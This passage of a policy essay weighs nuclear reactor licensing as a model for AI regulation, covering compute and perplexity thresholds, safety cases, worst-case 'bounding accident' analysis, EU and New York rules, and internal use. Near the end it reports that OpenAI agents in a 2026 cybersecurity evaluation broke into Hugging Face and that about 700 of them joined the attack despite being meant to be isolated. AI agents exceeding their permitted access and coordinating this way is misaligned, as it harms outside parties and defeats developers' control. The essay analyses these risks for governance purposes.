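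Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit to lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks instead of predicting text.

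The criticism is persuasive because developers would want a bad score on this test. A developer could add a last round of training that made its model worse at predicting ordinary text but no worse at programming or hacking. A cap on a reactor's power limits how fast fission products build up, however the operator runs it, but a limit on perplexity would not limit the model's other skills. The measure might still work as an early warning if outside testers examined models before the final stages of training, when developers have had less opportunity to distort it.

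### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most advanced AI. This agency would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute.

In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and colleagues drew on nuclear safety to argue that the developer of a high-risk AI system should have to show that it keeps the risks below acceptable levels, as the operator of a reactor does. The comparison is useful even if AI doesn't physically resemble a reactor, because in both cases a private company understands the hazard best, other people would suffer much of the harm, and waiting for a disaster to provide the evidence would be unacceptable.

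In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a central part of the comparison, arguing that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing how people will use it. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. The model lacks the context to tell these apart, so testing the model alone can't show whether it is safe. They would put more effort into defences elsewhere, such as email filters and checks on orders for dangerous biological material.

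In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan also warn against treating AI like nuclear material that governments must keep from spreading. They argue that strict control would concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave society with less experience of defending itself. A nuclear regulator can slow one industry without affecting most others, while rules on general-purpose AI would affect medicine, education and software.

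Both sides have a valid point, and they disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. Context matters a great deal for fraud, but much less for a serious cyberattack that a model can carry out by itself. Some parts of the comparison are also stronger than others.

| In reactor licensing | Closest match for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal power or weight of fuel | Training compute | Better methods keep changing what a given amount of compute can achieve |
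| Dose calculation | Capability evaluation | Analysts design dose calculations to overestimate harm, while evaluations can miss abilities |
| Cladding and containment | Safeguards and security | A single theft can put a model beyond all of them permanently |
| Distance to the fence | Limits on who may use the model | A copied model can run anywhere |

The difference in the second row matters most for sorting. In a dose calculation, an analyst who is unsure of a release fraction can choose a high one, but an evaluator who sees a model fail a task knows only that it failed with those instructions and tools. Even if a model fails a dangerous task 300 times in a row, the rule of three gives only 95% confidence that its success rate is below 1%, and at a rate of 1%, about 10,000 of a million attempts would succeed.

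#### A bounding accident for a model

A bounding accident works for a reactor because physics limits the release. The fuel element in the Davis analysis held 611 curies of iodine-131, so no accident could release more than that from it. An AI model has no such fixed inventory, because anyone who obtains its parameters can run as many copies as their hardware allows. If an attack by one copy cost $100 a day in computing, someone with $1 million a day could run 10,000 copies. The harm would then depend more on the attacker's budget than on anything the developer had measured.

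The hazard from an AI model can also grow after release, as people write better tools and instructions that make it more useful, whereas a reactor's decay heat falls from the moment it shuts down. Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that many such improvements raised performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, typically for less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

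European rules would not cover most of these changes. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model is responsible for the result only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, over 30 times the 1% of training compute that can be enough for a large improvement. The Commission sensibly set the threshold high to avoid burdening thousands of small companies that do ordinary fine-tuning. But compute is a poor way to identify the few modifications that matter, such as removing a model's safeguards.

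A usable bounding accident for AI would have to assume the worst on several points at once. The analyst could suppose that a thief publishes the model, users remove its safeguards and give it the best available tools, and a well-funded attacker runs it on as much hardware as they could realistically rent. The analyst would then add a margin for a few years of further improvement. If the harm were still tolerable, the model could go into a light tier without any analysis of its safeguards.

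*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) describes a similar proof, called an inability argument, in which the developer shows that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody controlled it. This is a good basis for exempting weak models, just as a 5-watt reactor needs no emergency cooling. The most capable models would fail this test, so their developers would have to rely on safeguards and monitoring and provide a much fuller analysis, as is required for a power station.

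Even for weak models, regulators would need an agreed level of tolerable harm and a backstop in case evaluators miss an ability, and they don't yet have either. The NRC could take its 1 rem criterion from existing guides on when to evacuate, but no government has published an equivalent for AI. As a backstop, a regulator could combine the capability test with a compute limit, much as the proposed Part 57 combines a dose test with a limit on fuel. A model would have to pass both to get the lighter treatment, so compute would be more useful in this role than as the only test.

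#### Who has to prove it

An applicant who wants lighter treatment for a reactor has to show that it qualifies. Under AI laws, by contrast, a model below the threshold is in the lighter tier automatically. In Europe, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has to show that it belongs in the lighter tier. Below that threshold, the Commission has to justify moving a model to the stricter tier, using criteria such as its size, data and compute, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists.

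Some default of this kind is unavoidable. The NRC oversees 31 research and test reactors, while public websites host more than a million AI models, nearly all of them harmless. If regulators asked every developer for a safety case, the few important ones would be hard to find among the rest. But the default should depend on more than compute. For instance, it could stop applying to a developer who trains a model on the outputs of a much more capable one, a technique called distillation that transfers skills with little compute. An earlier version of the New York law covered distilled models, according to National Law Review, but the final text has no such provision.

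Above the threshold, the burden of proof should stay with the developer, which has the test results and can run more tests. Otherwise, a regulator would have to rely on information the company controls to prove that a model is dangerous. The risk is that only large companies can afford to produce an impressive file of favourable evidence. Government testers, as in the SAFE AI Act, would reduce that advantage, though the agency would have to hire people whom AI companies pay very well.

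#### Research and internal use

Research reactors are regulated more lightly partly because Congress wanted to encourage research and partly because most of them can do little harm. The New York law exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state only to encourage research, whatever the size of the model. This does little harm at present because few universities could pay for 10²⁶ operations. Adding a capability limit would make the exemption safer if training becomes cheaper, without burdening ordinary researchers.

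Internal use at a large AI company is different because the newest model is often the most capable one in existence, and its safeguards may be unfinished. Staff also give such models access to code and computers so that the models can help with research. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another.

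Lawmakers have begun to cover the internal use of AI models. In New York, large developers will have to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. European rules apply to a model that a company uses internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is exempt. A model used purely to develop the next model could still fall outside the European definition. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have federal evaluators test how well models can carry out AI research by themselves.

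The main argument for a lighter tier is that developers have to run a model to find out what it can do. If they needed full approval first, they couldn't collect the evidence for the approval, and safety researchers would lose access to the models they most need to study. Nuclear engineers solve the same problem by starting a new reactor at almost zero power and raising the power in stages. An AI company could begin by running a few copies of a model on isolated computers, then add copies, tools and network access as the results came in. Under this approach, small, isolated experiments would deserve light rules. A company that runs thousands of agents with internet access would need to meet the standard for a public release, even if it never sells the model.
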